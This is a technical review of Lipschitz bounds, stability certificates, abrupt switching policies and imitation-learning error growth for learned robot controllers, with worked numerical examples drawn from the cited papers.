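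Whether smoothness belongs in the comfort class depends on whether a violation would only bother a passenger or could break a gearbox. Berducci and colleagues note that commands flipping between extremes do not transfer to real hardware because of actuator limits. In such cases, the actuator's rate limit could go in the safety class, and a tighter limit for the passenger's sake could go in the comfort class.

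In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022), moving a requirement into the safety class would mean assigning a cost of 1 when the machine violates it and keeping the expected discounted cost below a threshold d that the user chooses. Since a violation ends the episode, this is close to a chance constraint. With little discounting, d = 0.001 allows a violation in roughly one trip in a thousand. The controller must still be able to violate comfort requirements, as in the paper's example of a cart carrying an upright pole, which can pass under a hanging obstacle only by tipping the pole to an uncomfortable angle.

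Lexicographic methods instead rank the objectives and allow some tolerance on the higher-ranked one. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022), Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues let the developer set ε, the most return the policy may give up. Among all policies whose return is within ε of the best, the method looks for the one that loses least when noise corrupts its observations. If the best return is 100 and ε is 5, every policy that achieves at least 95 is a candidate. With an ordinary penalty weight, the developer does not know in advance how much return the policy will lose.

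The second objective of Jarne Ornia and colleagues is robustness to noise, which overlaps with smoothness but is not the same. A policy that ignores its observation is perfectly robust and perfectly smooth, and the tolerance ε keeps training from converging to such a policy when the task requires a reaction. They also describe a policy that is robust but not smooth. Suppose two actions are equally good in every state, and the policy uses one in half the states and the other in the rest. Noise in the observed state can switch the action but doesn't reduce the return, so the policy is maximally robust, but the command may jump at every step.

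A developer could instead make a measure of smoothness the second objective in a lexicographic search. The search would then keep the return within ε of the best and improve smoothness only as far as that allows, whereas DeCap is designed to meet stated limits on motion even if the return falls. If every policy within 5 points of the best return oscillates at 25 Hz, a lexicographic search with ε = 5 will choose a policy that does too.

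## What a Lipschitz bound on a policy proves

By definition, a sensor error e changes the action of a policy π with Lipschitz bound L by at most L · ‖e‖. With L = 4 per metre, an error of 1 cm changes the action by at most 0.04. This holds for any robot, task or training method, but any claim about how the robot will move also requires a model of the robot.

The limit covers deliberate errors as well as noise. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) describes an attacker who looks for the error of a given size that changes the action most. Training a policy against such attacks shows only how much damage the attacks found so far can do, and a better search may find a worse one. A Lipschitz bound limits the effect of every error of that size, including those nobody has tried. It also covers errors caused by delay. If a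 robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, a position reading 0.1 seconds old is wrong by 5 cm, which with L = 4 changes the action by at most 0.2.

The guarantee is weaker for policies with many inputs. Suppose a policy reads a camera image of 10,000 pixels and each pixel is off by 0.01. The Euclidean norm of the error is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, so a bound of 4 allows the action to change by 4, which is twice the width of its range from −1 to 1.

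### Computing a bound

A typical policy network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying an activation function to each entry of the result. Common activation functions, such as tanh and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never enlarge the difference between two inputs. A weight matrix multiplies the size of that difference by at most the matrix's norm. The product of all the weight matrices' norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the network.

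A small network from Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, shows how loose this product can be. It has two hidden neurons and simplifies to

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The first layer passes x to both neurons with weight 1, and the second combines their outputs with weights 1 and −1. Each weight matrix has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The slope of f is the slope of one tanh minus the slope of the other, and its largest absolute value is about 0.93. The product is more than twice the true Lipschitz constant because it covers the case where the changes in the two neurons add up, while this network subtracts one from the other.

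The gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant can grow with depth. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that the product is exact only if each activation layer lines up the direction one weight matrix stretches most with the direction the next matrix stretches most. In an idealised case with very wide layers, random directions and one dominant direction per matrix, the product is too large by a factor of about π for each activation layer. For a network with five weight matrices and four activation layers, the total factor is π⁴, or about 97. Trained networks don't have random directions, and Scaman and Virmaux treat this figure as the most that a finer method could gain.

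Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained tighter bounds with a method called LipSDP, which makes fuller use of the limits on the activation slopes. The two-neuron network is small enough to do this by hand. Let the input change by d and the two tanh outputs by p and q. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, p lies between 0 and d, which is the same as p(d − p) ≥ 0. Likewise, q(d − q) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by p − q, and multiplying out confirms that

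d² − (p − q)² = (d − p − q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(d − q).

No term on the right can be negative, so |p − q| ≤ |d|, and 1 is a Lipschitz bound.

For a larger network, a computer searches for the multipliers (both are 2 here) that make such an argument work with the smallest possible bound. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that can be solved in polynomial time. LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, took about 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 12 minutes for 3,000. They split very deep networks into short pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product of norms. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives a decomposition that yields the same bound as the undivided problem. However, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep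 Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods based on LipSDP still scale much less well than the product of norms.

Fazlyab and colleagues' most accurate version of LipSDP is wrong. It assumes that when two neurons share an activation function, the difference between them obeys the same slope limits as each neuron does. Pauli and colleagues disproved this with two ReLU neurons. One neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and its output stays at 0, while the other's input rises from 0 to 1 and its output rises by 1. The changes in input differ by 0.5 and the changes in output by −1, which gives a slope of −2, outside ReLU's limits of 0 and 1. For the two-neuron tanh network, the faulty version accepts any positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound. The calculation above is unaffected because it uses a separate multiplier for each neuron. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*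 (2026) states LipSDP with the original lemma's set of multipliers, so anyone implementing the method from that formula should drop the terms that couple neurons.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard even with two weight matrices. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating it within any given factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks.

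In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) found that the difficulty persists even for a simple network, the sum ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x). Its Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtainable by adding up some of the aᵢ. With 100 neurons there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, but at most 200 of them can give the longest vector if the network has two inputs, and at most nearly 4 trillion if it has ten. For any fixed number of inputs, the work grows polynomially with the number of neurons, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs. They proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this rise in the exponent. Computing the constant exactly is therefore realistic for a controller with two or three inputs but unlikely to be feasible for a humanoid with dozens.

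A developer can still find a valid upper bound, but these results make it hard to know how loose that bound is. Barbara and colleagues measure its tightness as the ratio of the steepest response a search can find to the certified bound. For ReLU networks, an exact algorithm can also compute the Lipschitz constant over a stated region. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan, 2020) used this algorithm to measure the error of other estimates.

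### Building the bound into the network

Some network designs satisfy a chosen bound whatever weights training produces. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm, so that the product of norms is 1, and a final scaling by γ gives a bound of γ. Because the product of norms can overestimate a network's steepest slope, this method can restrict the network more than the bound requires. The two-neuron network already satisfies a bound of 1, but spectral normalisation would divide both of its matrices by √2 and cut its steepest slope to about 0.47.

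Orthogonal layers waste less of the allowance because they preserve the length of every vector. Barbara and colleagues describe one that starts from any square matrix P, forms A = P − Pᵀ, and uses the weight matrix W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, a construction called the Cayley transform. The sandwich layer goes further by building in the reasoning of LipSDP. It computes

g(x) = √2 · Aᵀ Ψ σ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹ B x + b),

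where σ is the activation function, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B here are matrices that satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Every such layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, even though the norms of its two weight matrices can multiply to more than 1. Apart from the constant −0.5, the two-neuron network is itself a sandwich layer, with Ψ = I, B = (1, 1)/√2 and A = (1, −1)/√2. A sandwich design with a bound of 1 can therefore keep this network as it is. The difference also mattered in Barbara and colleagues' experiments with the video game Pong, where spectral normalisation cost far more performance.

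Pauli and colleagues impose a LipSDP bound on an ordinary network during training. They keep two copies of the weights, one that fits the data and one that satisfies the bound, and training reduces the difference between them. Their guarantee applies only to the copy that satisfies the bound, so a developer has to deploy that one.

LipsNet, the policy network of Song and colleagues, divides a network's output by the norm of that network's Jacobian at the current observation, then multiplies the result by K, a factor that training can adjust. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and this scaling keeps the slope within each piece at or below K. It does not by itself prevent a jump where two pieces meet. For example, if the unscaled output is 1 + x for negative x and 1 + 3x for positive x, the scaled output drops from K to K/3 as x rises past zero. Anyone relying on K as a Lipschitz bound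 should therefore also test pairs of observations on either side of such boundaries.

### How errors grow in the closed loop

In the closed loop, the effect of a sensor error carries over into later steps. Let the next state be F(x, u), and suppose that F changes by at most a times the change in the state x plus b times the change in the action u. Take two runs from the same starting state, one with perfect sensors and one with errors of at most ε, and let D be the distance between their states at time t. The observations differ by at most D + ε and the actions by at most L(D + ε), so

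D_{t+1} ≤ (a + bL) · D_t + bLε.

If the factor ρ = a + bL is above 1, this gives

D_t ≤ bLε · (ρᵗ − 1)/(ρ − 1),

which grows exponentially.

Suppose a robot stays where it is when the action is zero, so a = 1, and full action moves it 1 cm per step, so b = 0.01 m. With L = 4 per metre, the factor a + bL is 1.04. For a sensor error of 1 cm, the bound on D is (1.04ᵗ − 1) cm. At 50 steps a second, that is about 6 cm after one second and about 180 m after five. The robot can travel only 2.5 m in five seconds, so the bound is useless by then.

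The recursion uses the size of the policy's response but not its direction. The policy u = −4x steers back towards zero and gives x′ = 0.96x − 0.04e, where x′ is the next state, so the two runs never differ by more than 1 cm. The policy u = +4x steers away from zero, and a constant error of 1 cm drives the runs apart exactly as fast as the bound allows until the action reaches its limit. Both policies have a Lipschitz constant of 4, so no argument based only on a, b and L can show which one keeps the runs close together.

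The bound becomes useful if the loop contracts, that is, if a + bL < 1. The runs then never differ by more than bLε/(1 − a − bL). If the robot's own dynamics shrink differences by a tenth at each step, then a = 0.9, a + bL = 0.94, and the runs differ by at most about 0.7 cm. The loop would contract for any L below (1 − a)/b = 10.

The values of a and b depend on the norm. For example, the machine x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂′ = 0.5x₂ always settles to zero, but it first moves from the state (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), so a is above 1 in the Euclidean norm. If distance is measured as the larger of |x₁| and 10|x₂|, a falls to 0.7. A failed test may therefore only mean that the norm was a poor choice. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses weighted norms to tighten its bounds on the networks themselves. To extend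 a check from grid points to the states between them, it uses a constant that contains the product L_f(L_π + 1), where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the machine's dynamics and L_π is that of the policy.

### Small gains and certified stability

Control theory has a version of the contraction condition for whole signals. The gain of a system is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output signal and the size of its input signal, where size means the square root of total energy over time. Suppose the machine has gain G from action to state, the policy has Lipschitz constant L and outputs zero at the rest state, and a disturbance e adds to the action. Then, starting from rest,

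‖x‖ ≤ G · (‖e‖ + L‖x‖), and so ‖x‖ ≤ G/(1 − GL) · ‖e‖ if GL < 1.

The last condition is the small-gain condition. For the robot with a = 0.9 and b = 0.01, G is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, which again gives L < 10. The argument holds only if G is finite, so the machine must settle without help from the policy.

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a practical test for learned policies. They describe the machine in continuous time by

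dx/dt = Ax + Bu + g(x),

where A and B are known matrices and g is a nonlinear remainder about which only certain limits are known. In place of one Lipschitz constant, they give each derivative of an action with respect to an observation its own lower and upper limit.

A one-dimensional machine shows what separate limits add. Let dx/dt = −x + π(x) + e with π(0) = 0, and let V = x²/2 measure the distance from rest. Then

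dV/dt = −x² + x·π(x) + x·e.

If we know only that the slope of π lies between −L and L, then x·π(x) is at most Lx². With L below 1, V must fall whenever |x| exceeds |e|/(1 − L). If the slope instead lies between −10 and 0.5, the Lipschitz constant may be as high as 10, far more than the small-gain condition allows. But x·π(x) is then at most 0.5x², so V still falls whenever |x| exceeds 2|e|. In this model, a steep response towards the target does no harm, so only the part of the response that pushes away from the target needs a tight limit.

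For machines with many state variables, Jin and Lavaei use a semidefinite program to look for a suitable V = xᵀPx. If it finds one, every policy whose derivatives stay within the limits gives a finite gain from disturbances to the state. The proof does not depend on the policy's weights, so it also covers a policy that changes during learning. Jin and Lavaei applied the test to four simulated aircraft flying in formation and to a simulated power grid. The largest Lipschitz constant they could certify depended on how much they specified about the controllers:

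| Information used | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each controller uses | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the usual sign of each derivative | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The last row has weaker support than the others. Jin and Lavaei took the signs from derivatives they had observed during training, with a small margin for exceptions. But the proof requires the limits to hold throughout the region it covers, which samples can't establish. They enforced the limit on the Lipschitz constant more strictly, by scaling down the network's weights whenever the constant exceeded it. In the power-grid simulation, a policy trained without such limits grew steadily more sensitive. Its performance began to fall after about 500 training iterations, and it eventually destabilised the grid.

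The certificate also depends on assumptions about the controlled system. The linear part must be stable without the learned policy, so in both cases an ordinary controller had to stabilise the system first. The limits on g hold only while the aircraft's roll angles stay within 90 degrees and the grid's phase differences within 60 degrees. The theorem covers continuous time, so applying it to a policy that acts 50 times a second requires a further argument about sampling. The theorem proves a finite gain, which limits total energy but still allows a brief large deviation.

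Another way to train for stability is to measure it directly in the closed loop. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) adjusts the policy until a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from rest like V above, falls by at least a set amount on average over sampled states. This condition depends on whether the policy pushes the system in the right direction, which a Lipschitz constant doesn't measure. However, the function can still rise in some states when the average falls.

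### A machine that needs feedback

Many machines don't settle by themselves. A simple model of one is

x′ = 1.2x + u,

where x is the distance from the target in metres. If nothing acts on the machine, its distance grows by a fifth at every step. Let the policy be u = −k(x + e), where the sensor error e is at most 0.01 m. Its Lipschitz constant is k, and the closed loop follows

x′ = (1.2 − k)x − k·e.

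The loop is stable only if 1.2 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. Once the effect of the starting state has died out, the error is at most 0.01k/(1 − |1.2 − k|).

| Gain k | Factor 1.2 − k | Worst steady error (m) | Largest change in command per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | Grows without limit | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
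| 2.3 | −1.1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The policy u = 0 is perfectly smooth, but a machine that follows it from 1 cm off target is 38 cm away after 20 steps. Of the two stable policies with the lowest gains, the one with k = 0.3 sends a much smoother command, but its worst steady error is two and a half times as large because it corrects so slowly that the effects of a constant sensor error accumulate. The worst-case error is smallest at k = 1.2. It rises again at higher gains because the policy amplifies the noise and overshoots.

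The recursion cannot certify any of these policies, because this machine has a = 1.2 and b = 1, which makes the factor 1.2 + k, and that is above 1 for every k. The small-gain condition doesn't apply either, because the machine has no finite gain without feedback. An engineer could follow Jin and Lavaei's advice for unstable systems by adding a fixed controller and letting the learned policy supply only a correction v(x). With a fixed gain of 0.7, the machine becomes x′ = 0.5x + v, apart from the sensor error, and the contraction condition holds for any correction with a Lipschitz constant below 0.5. For linear corrections, this covers total gains between 0.2 and 1.2. With a fixed gain of 1.2, the machine becomes x′ = v and the limit on the correction's Lipschitz constant rises to 1, which covers the whole stable range between 0.2 and 2.2. The bound then applies only to the learned correction,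 and the complete controller is often steeper.

### What has to be known about the machine

Each conclusion about the closed loop requires more knowledge of the machine than the bound on the action did.

| Conclusion | About the policy | About the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor error moves the action by at most Lε | A bound L that covers both the true and the measured observation | Only the largest sensor error ε |
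| Two runs separate no faster than the recursion allows | The same | Sensitivities a and b for all states the runs can reach |
| Two runs stay close forever | The same | a + bL < 1 in some norm |
| Disturbances have a finite effect | Limits on each derivative | A stable linear part and limits on the nonlinear remainder |
| The machine never hits an obstacle | Its actions in every state the machine can reach | Dynamics, starting states, disturbances, actuator limits and the position of the obstacle |

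A stable loop can still hit a wall. Suppose the machine starts at x = 0.5 and there is a wall at x = −0.3. With k = 2 and no sensor error, the next state is 1.2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.4, which is past the wall, although without the wall the machine would have settled at zero. With k = 1.2, it reaches zero in one step. A Lipschitz bound of 2 allows both policies, as well as u = 0, under which the machine drifts away from the wall and never returns.

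Actuator limits also restrict the states from which a policy can recover. If the action must lie between −1 and 1, the strongest possible correction at x = 5 gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so x stays at 5. From any larger value, x grows at every step, whatever the policy does.

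## Proofs that safe control sometimes needs an abrupt or sensitive policy

In some tasks no policy with a Lipschitz bound is safe, however large the bound. This happens when a controller must choose between two ways round an obstacle. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a crate 5 m ahead that extends 0.5 m to either side of the centre line. Let y be the robot's offset from that line, positive to the left. The policy sets the sideways speed to k·y, which steers the robot further to the side it is already on. A starting offset y₀ then grows to y₀·e^(kt) after t seconds, and the robot clears the crate only if it is at least 0.5 m from the line after 5 seconds.

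With k = 1 per second, the robot hits the crate from any start within 3.4 mm of the line. With k = 2, only starts within 0.023 mm fail. Raising k narrows the strip of failing starts but never removes it, because a robot that starts at exactly y = 0 gets a sideways speed of zero and drives straight ahead. If the robot instead moves left at 0.2 m/s whenever y ≥ 0 and right at 0.2 m/s otherwise, it clears the crate from every start. But this abrupt policy jumps at y = 0, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

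### The loop argument

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem is not specific to the formula k·y. It considers a machine that moves according to dx/dt = f(x, u), with a policy u = π(x) that depends only on the current state. Both f and π are Lipschitz. The state must stay in a permitted region from time 0 to time T, and from every allowed starting state the machine must be in a goal region at time T.

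Their proof begins with the fact that the state at any later time changes continuously with the starting state. This holds because dx/dt is a Lipschitz function of the state, with constant at most L_f(1 + L_π), so a standard theorem on differential equations gives exactly one trajectory from each start and guarantees the continuity. The distance between two trajectories may still grow exponentially with time, as in the closed-loop recursion.

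When every point on a closed loop of starting states moves under a Lipschitz policy, the loop may stretch and twist like a rubber band, but it never tears. A safe policy keeps the whole loop out of the obstacle at all times and has it inside the goal region at time T. If that region has no hole or obstacle inside it, the loop can then shrink to a point there. The motion and the shrinking together take the original loop to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible for a loop around a pillar. So if the starting states encircle an obstacle and the goal region does not, no Lipschitz policy is safe from all of them. This applies, for example, to a warehouse robot that may start anywhere around a pillar and has to be at its charger after one minute.

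Zou and colleagues call a set contractible if every loop in it can shrink to a point inside the permitted region. They apply the same reasoning to the set of all state–time pairs that the machine passes through, which gives a separate theorem about optimality. In the crate example, the starts lie on a line in front of the crate and do not encircle it. But suppose the best plan takes start a past the crate on the left to a′, and start b past it on the right to b′. The path from a to a′, across the goal region to b′, back to b and along the starting line to a is a loop around the crate. If a continuous policy followed this plan and were safe from every start between a and b, the loop could shrink to a point without crossing the crate, which is impossible. Any continuous policy that follows the plan therefore hits the crate from some start between a and b.

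The policy u = 0.5(1 − y) can still get every robot past the crate on one side, by steering it towards a line 1 m to the left of the centre. A robot that starts 1 m to the right of the centre is 0.84 m to the left of it after 5 seconds, and robots that start further left also clear the crate. This policy is safe with a Lipschitz constant of only 0.5, while the two-sided policy with a constant of 2 is unsafe. However, the robot on the right has to make a detour when it could have driven straight past.

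### The vehicle experiments

Zou and colleagues developed multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), a method for training abrupt policies. The network outputs two candidate actions, each with a probability, and the deployed controller takes the more probable one. The action jumps where the two probabilities cross. Spectral normalisation with a limit of 1.0 makes the network less likely to approximate the jump with a very steep continuous function, so the controller combines smoothing with switching.

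In the simulated Bypass task, a vehicle had to get round a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the Encounter task, it had to pass ahead of or yield to a vehicle approaching from the left. During training, MUPO and a standard method with a continuous policy earned similar returns, and both seemed to satisfy the safety constraint. Zou and colleagues then started the Bypass vehicle at lateral offsets of −0.01, 0 and 0.01 m. The MUPO policy switched sides abruptly between these starts. The continuous policy changed its steering gradually, which led to a constraint violation near the centre. In Encounter, the continuous policies similarly blended accelerating with braking.

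The physical test used a wheeled warehouse robot that drove at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle in the middle of its path. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. With the MUPO policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position tried. The paper does not give the number of runs for each policy, so the test shows that the failure can occur on hardware but not how often.

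These experiments don't show that every continuous policy would fail. All the Bypass vehicles approach the obstacle from the same direction, so a smooth policy that always passes on the left may exist. In Encounter, a vehicle could always yield. Zou and colleagues state that continuous policies inevitably violate the constraint, but this applies to policies that try to go both ways, which is what their training produced.

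They also say that random tests rarely sample the failing states, and suggest this is why earlier studies missed the problem. In the crate example, if starts are uniformly distributed up to 1 m on either side of the line, about one in 300 fails with k = 1 and about one in 44,000 with k = 2. A thousand random runs would very probably miss the failure at k = 2, but a developer who knows the argument can find it with one run from the centre.

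### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the robot to be at the goal at the same time T from every start. A smooth policy can work if the robot only has to visit the goal at some moment. For example, if the goal lies on a ring around the pillar and the robot starts somewhere on that ring, the policy "drive anticlockwise around the pillar" is smooth, never hits the pillar and visits the goal from every start. The rubber band rotates but never lies entirely inside the goal region, so the proof does not apply. A smooth solution may therefore exist for a robot that patrols even when none exists for a robot that has to park.

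The proof also assumes that the policy is deterministic and memoryless. Letting the policy vary continuously with time as well as state does not help, because nearby starts still lead to nearby outcomes. The same is true of adding a low-pass filter or any other memory that starts from the same value and changes continuously. The controller has to make a choice that can differ between neighbouring starts. It could choose at random, with the probability of going left rising smoothly from 0 on the far right to 1 on the far left. Each run would still contain an abrupt choice, and the robot would have to remember it, because if it drew again at every step near the centre, its moves to the left and right would largely cancel.

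The loop argument works for a pillar that reaches from floor to ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a continuous policy for a drone facing a ball in mid-air, because a loop can slip over the ball. That case is covered by an older result from control theory, which Berkane and Bisoffi (2019) describe as well known in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*. Continuous feedback that doesn't depend on time cannot bring a vehicle to rest at a target from every starting point when an obstacle makes the free space topologically different from ordinary space. According to *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), continuous feedback can achieve at best "almost global" stability, in which the starting points that don't lead to the target have zero total volume.

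A deadline enlarges the set of starting points that an "almost global" guarantee excludes. With unlimited time, the policy k·y would eventually move the robot away from every starting point except y = 0. The robot approaching the crate has only 5 seconds, so the policy fails in a strip of positive width around y = 0.

### Switching without chattering

Sensor noise can make an abrupt policy reverse its command rapidly, which control engineers call chattering. Suppose the robot starts 1 mm to the left of the line, the policy runs 50 times a second, and the sensor error alternates between +10 mm and −10 mm. The first reading is +11 mm, so the robot moves left by 0.2 m/s × 0.02 s = 4 mm, to 5 mm left of the line. The next reading is −5 mm, so it moves 4 mm back to the right. The command keeps reversing 50 times a second until the robot hits the crate. MUPO chooses the more probable action separately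 at each step, so nothing in its design prevents chattering at the boundary.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, where the threshold for leaving a mode differs from the threshold for entering it. The robot remembers whether it chose left or right, and switches only when a reading lies more than 3 cm on the other side of the line. In the example, it chooses left at the first reading and clears the crate, because no later reading comes near −3 cm. If the largest error is ε, the robot can be at most ε on the wrong side when it chooses, and the next reading can be wrong by another ε. A threshold above 2ε therefore prevents noise from reversing the choice. The policy is still abrupt, because two robots that start a millimetre apart may go opposite ways.

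Berkane and Bisoffi use hysteresis to switch between a controller that heads for the target and one that avoids the obstacle. They prove that, with this design, a vehicle able to move in any commanded direction never enters a spherical obstacle and converges to the target from every permitted start. A later version, in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021), also guarantees a bounded command and some robustness to perturbations, and it uses the ordinary controller away from the obstacle.

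*Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) applies the idea to learned policies. Its examples show that policies trained with PPO and DQN, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, can fail under small measurement noise near critical points, where the right decision changes. The method divides the environment into two sets that overlap at those points, and widens the overlap by tracing the machine's motion backwards from them. It trains a separate policy on each set and switches between them with hysteresis. The guarantee holds only for noise up to a stated magnitude, so the developer has to know how large the sensor error can be.

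An abrupt policy can produce smooth motion. Without sensor noise, the robot that starts 1 mm left of the line commands 0.2 m/s to the left at every step until it has passed the crate, even though the policy has an infinite Lipschitz constant at y = 0. If the choice requires the command to change during a run, the controller can switch its internal mode at once and then ramp the command gradually. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* includes a design in which the mode jumps but the control input stays smooth.

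For such tasks, a requirement can combine a Lipschitz bound within each mode with a cap on how much the command changes per step. A single Lipschitz bound across both modes would rule out the switch, but the cap allows it if the robot decides early enough to finish changing its command at the capped rate.

### Learning a smooth policy from demonstrations

Even when a smooth safe policy exists, a learner restricted to smooth policies may be unable to find it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies how fast errors compound when a learner has to reproduce an expert's behaviour from recorded runs. The learner cannot query the expert or try out the machine, and it does not know the machine's dynamics. Its small mistakes carry it into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes.

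Their proof uses pairs of machines that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of its parameter, the pair is

Machine A: p′ = 1.5p + 0.75q + u, q′ = −0.75p + v

Machine B: p′ = −0.875p + 0.75q + u, q′ = v

where p and q describe the state, u and v are the actions, and a prime marks the next step. Both machines settle to zero if left alone. The expert for A applies u = −1.5p − 0.75q and v = 0.75p, while the expert for B applies u = 0.875p − 0.75q and v = 0. Each expert brings its own machine to rest in one step.

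Suppose that all demonstrations start with p = 0. Both experts then output u = −0.75q and v = 0, and both machines go straight to rest, so the learner cannot tell from the recordings which machine it has or how to respond to p. A learner that copies the −0.75q and adds a response a·p gets p′ = (1.5 + a)p on machine A and p′ = (a − 0.875)p on machine B. These two factors differ by 2.375, so for any a at least one has absolute value 1.1875 or more. On that machine, an initial error of 1 mm in p grows to at least about 31 mm in 20 steps.

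The part of the expert's action that the learner copied causes the trouble. In machine A, a rise in p lowers q, and the lower q then pulls p back down. The expert's −0.75q term cancels this restoring effect, and its −1.5p term replaces it. The learner has copied the −0.75q term but not the −1.5p term, so it cancels the restoring effect without replacing it.

Smoothness matters because every smooth policy is nearly linear close to the origin, where a single gain a describes its response to p. Simchowitz and colleagues extended the linear example to a general theorem by adding a separate region of starting states where the expert's action is a nonlinear function that the learner can only approximate. The approximation error causes the initial perturbation in p.

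Their theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state, have a mean action with Lipschitz constant L and second derivatives of at most M, and add noise, if any, whose distribution does not depend on the state. If ε is the error achievable on the expert's own states, every algorithm that returns such a policy has, on at least one problem in the family, an error in operation of at least

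C · min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²)),

where H is the number of steps and C is a constant. The factor 1.05^H reaches about 131 after 100 steps, which take two seconds at 50 Hz. The second term limits how far the guaranteed growth goes, and doubling L cuts this limit to a quarter. The theorem thus becomes weaker for more sensitive policies. It applies to any method that learns only from the recordings, including reinforcement learning on recorded data.

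The result is a worst case over a constructed family and does not predict a growth rate for any particular robot. It also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy stabilises the actual machine, its error in operation is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its error on the expert's states, where C and ρ now describe how strongly and how long disturbances persist. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 4, the factor is 60 however long the run lasts. A smaller Lipschitz constant lowers this factor, but the bound applies only once someone has shown that the policy stabilises the machine.

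### Ways to avoid compounding errors

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the escape routes with a one-dimensional machine whose sign is unknown. Take the unstable machine from the previous section, but let it follow either x′ = 1.2x + u or x′ = −1.2x + u. With u = kx, the factors are 1.2 + k and −1.2 + k, so one of them always has size 1.2 or more. Several policies outside the theorem's class still bring x to zero:

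- A policy that alternates between −1.2x and +1.2x reaches zero in at most two steps, although x may first grow to 2.4 times its size.
- A policy with memory can measure the sign from the first step and then cancel it exactly.
- A policy that picks −1.2x or +1.2x by a coin toss has a chance of only 1 in 1,024 of still being away from zero after ten steps. In those rare runs, however, the error has grown more than 6,000-fold.
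- A deterministic policy can switch between the two responses on successively smaller intervals around zero, which makes it extremely abrupt there.

These techniques stop working for unstable machines with enough state variables. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow by a factor of 2^H, up to a constant limit, for any learner that has only the expert's recordings. The recordings lack information about the unstable machine, and no choice of policy can make up for that.

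Robot developers already use a simpler form of memory called action chunking. The policy observes the state once, outputs several actions and executes them all before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable without feedback. This remedy doesn't need an abrupt policy, because each chunk is a smooth, Lipschitz function of the state observed at its start.

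The two machines show why chunk length matters. Suppose a learner ignores p and copies the demonstrations, which apply −0.75q on the first step and zero afterwards. If it chooses a new action at each step, an error in p grows by half per step on machine A. With chunks of four actions, the error still grows by a factor of 1.58 per chunk. Chunks of eight give the machine's own stability enough time to reduce the error, which shrinks to 0.90 of its size per chunk on machine A and to 0.34 on machine B. But a robot that executes eight actions at 50 Hz without new sensor readings goes about 0.16 seconds between readings, so it can't respond to a person who steps in front of it until the chunk ends.

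In simulations of the hard construction, Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies trained by ordinary imitation controlled the machine worse as training continued, even though their error on held-out expert data kept falling. A developer who checked only that error would have missed the failure. Sending random commands, or none at all, eventually beat every learned policy, because the machine settles by itself. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from a learned random process, did better than ordinary imitation, and chunking improved them further.

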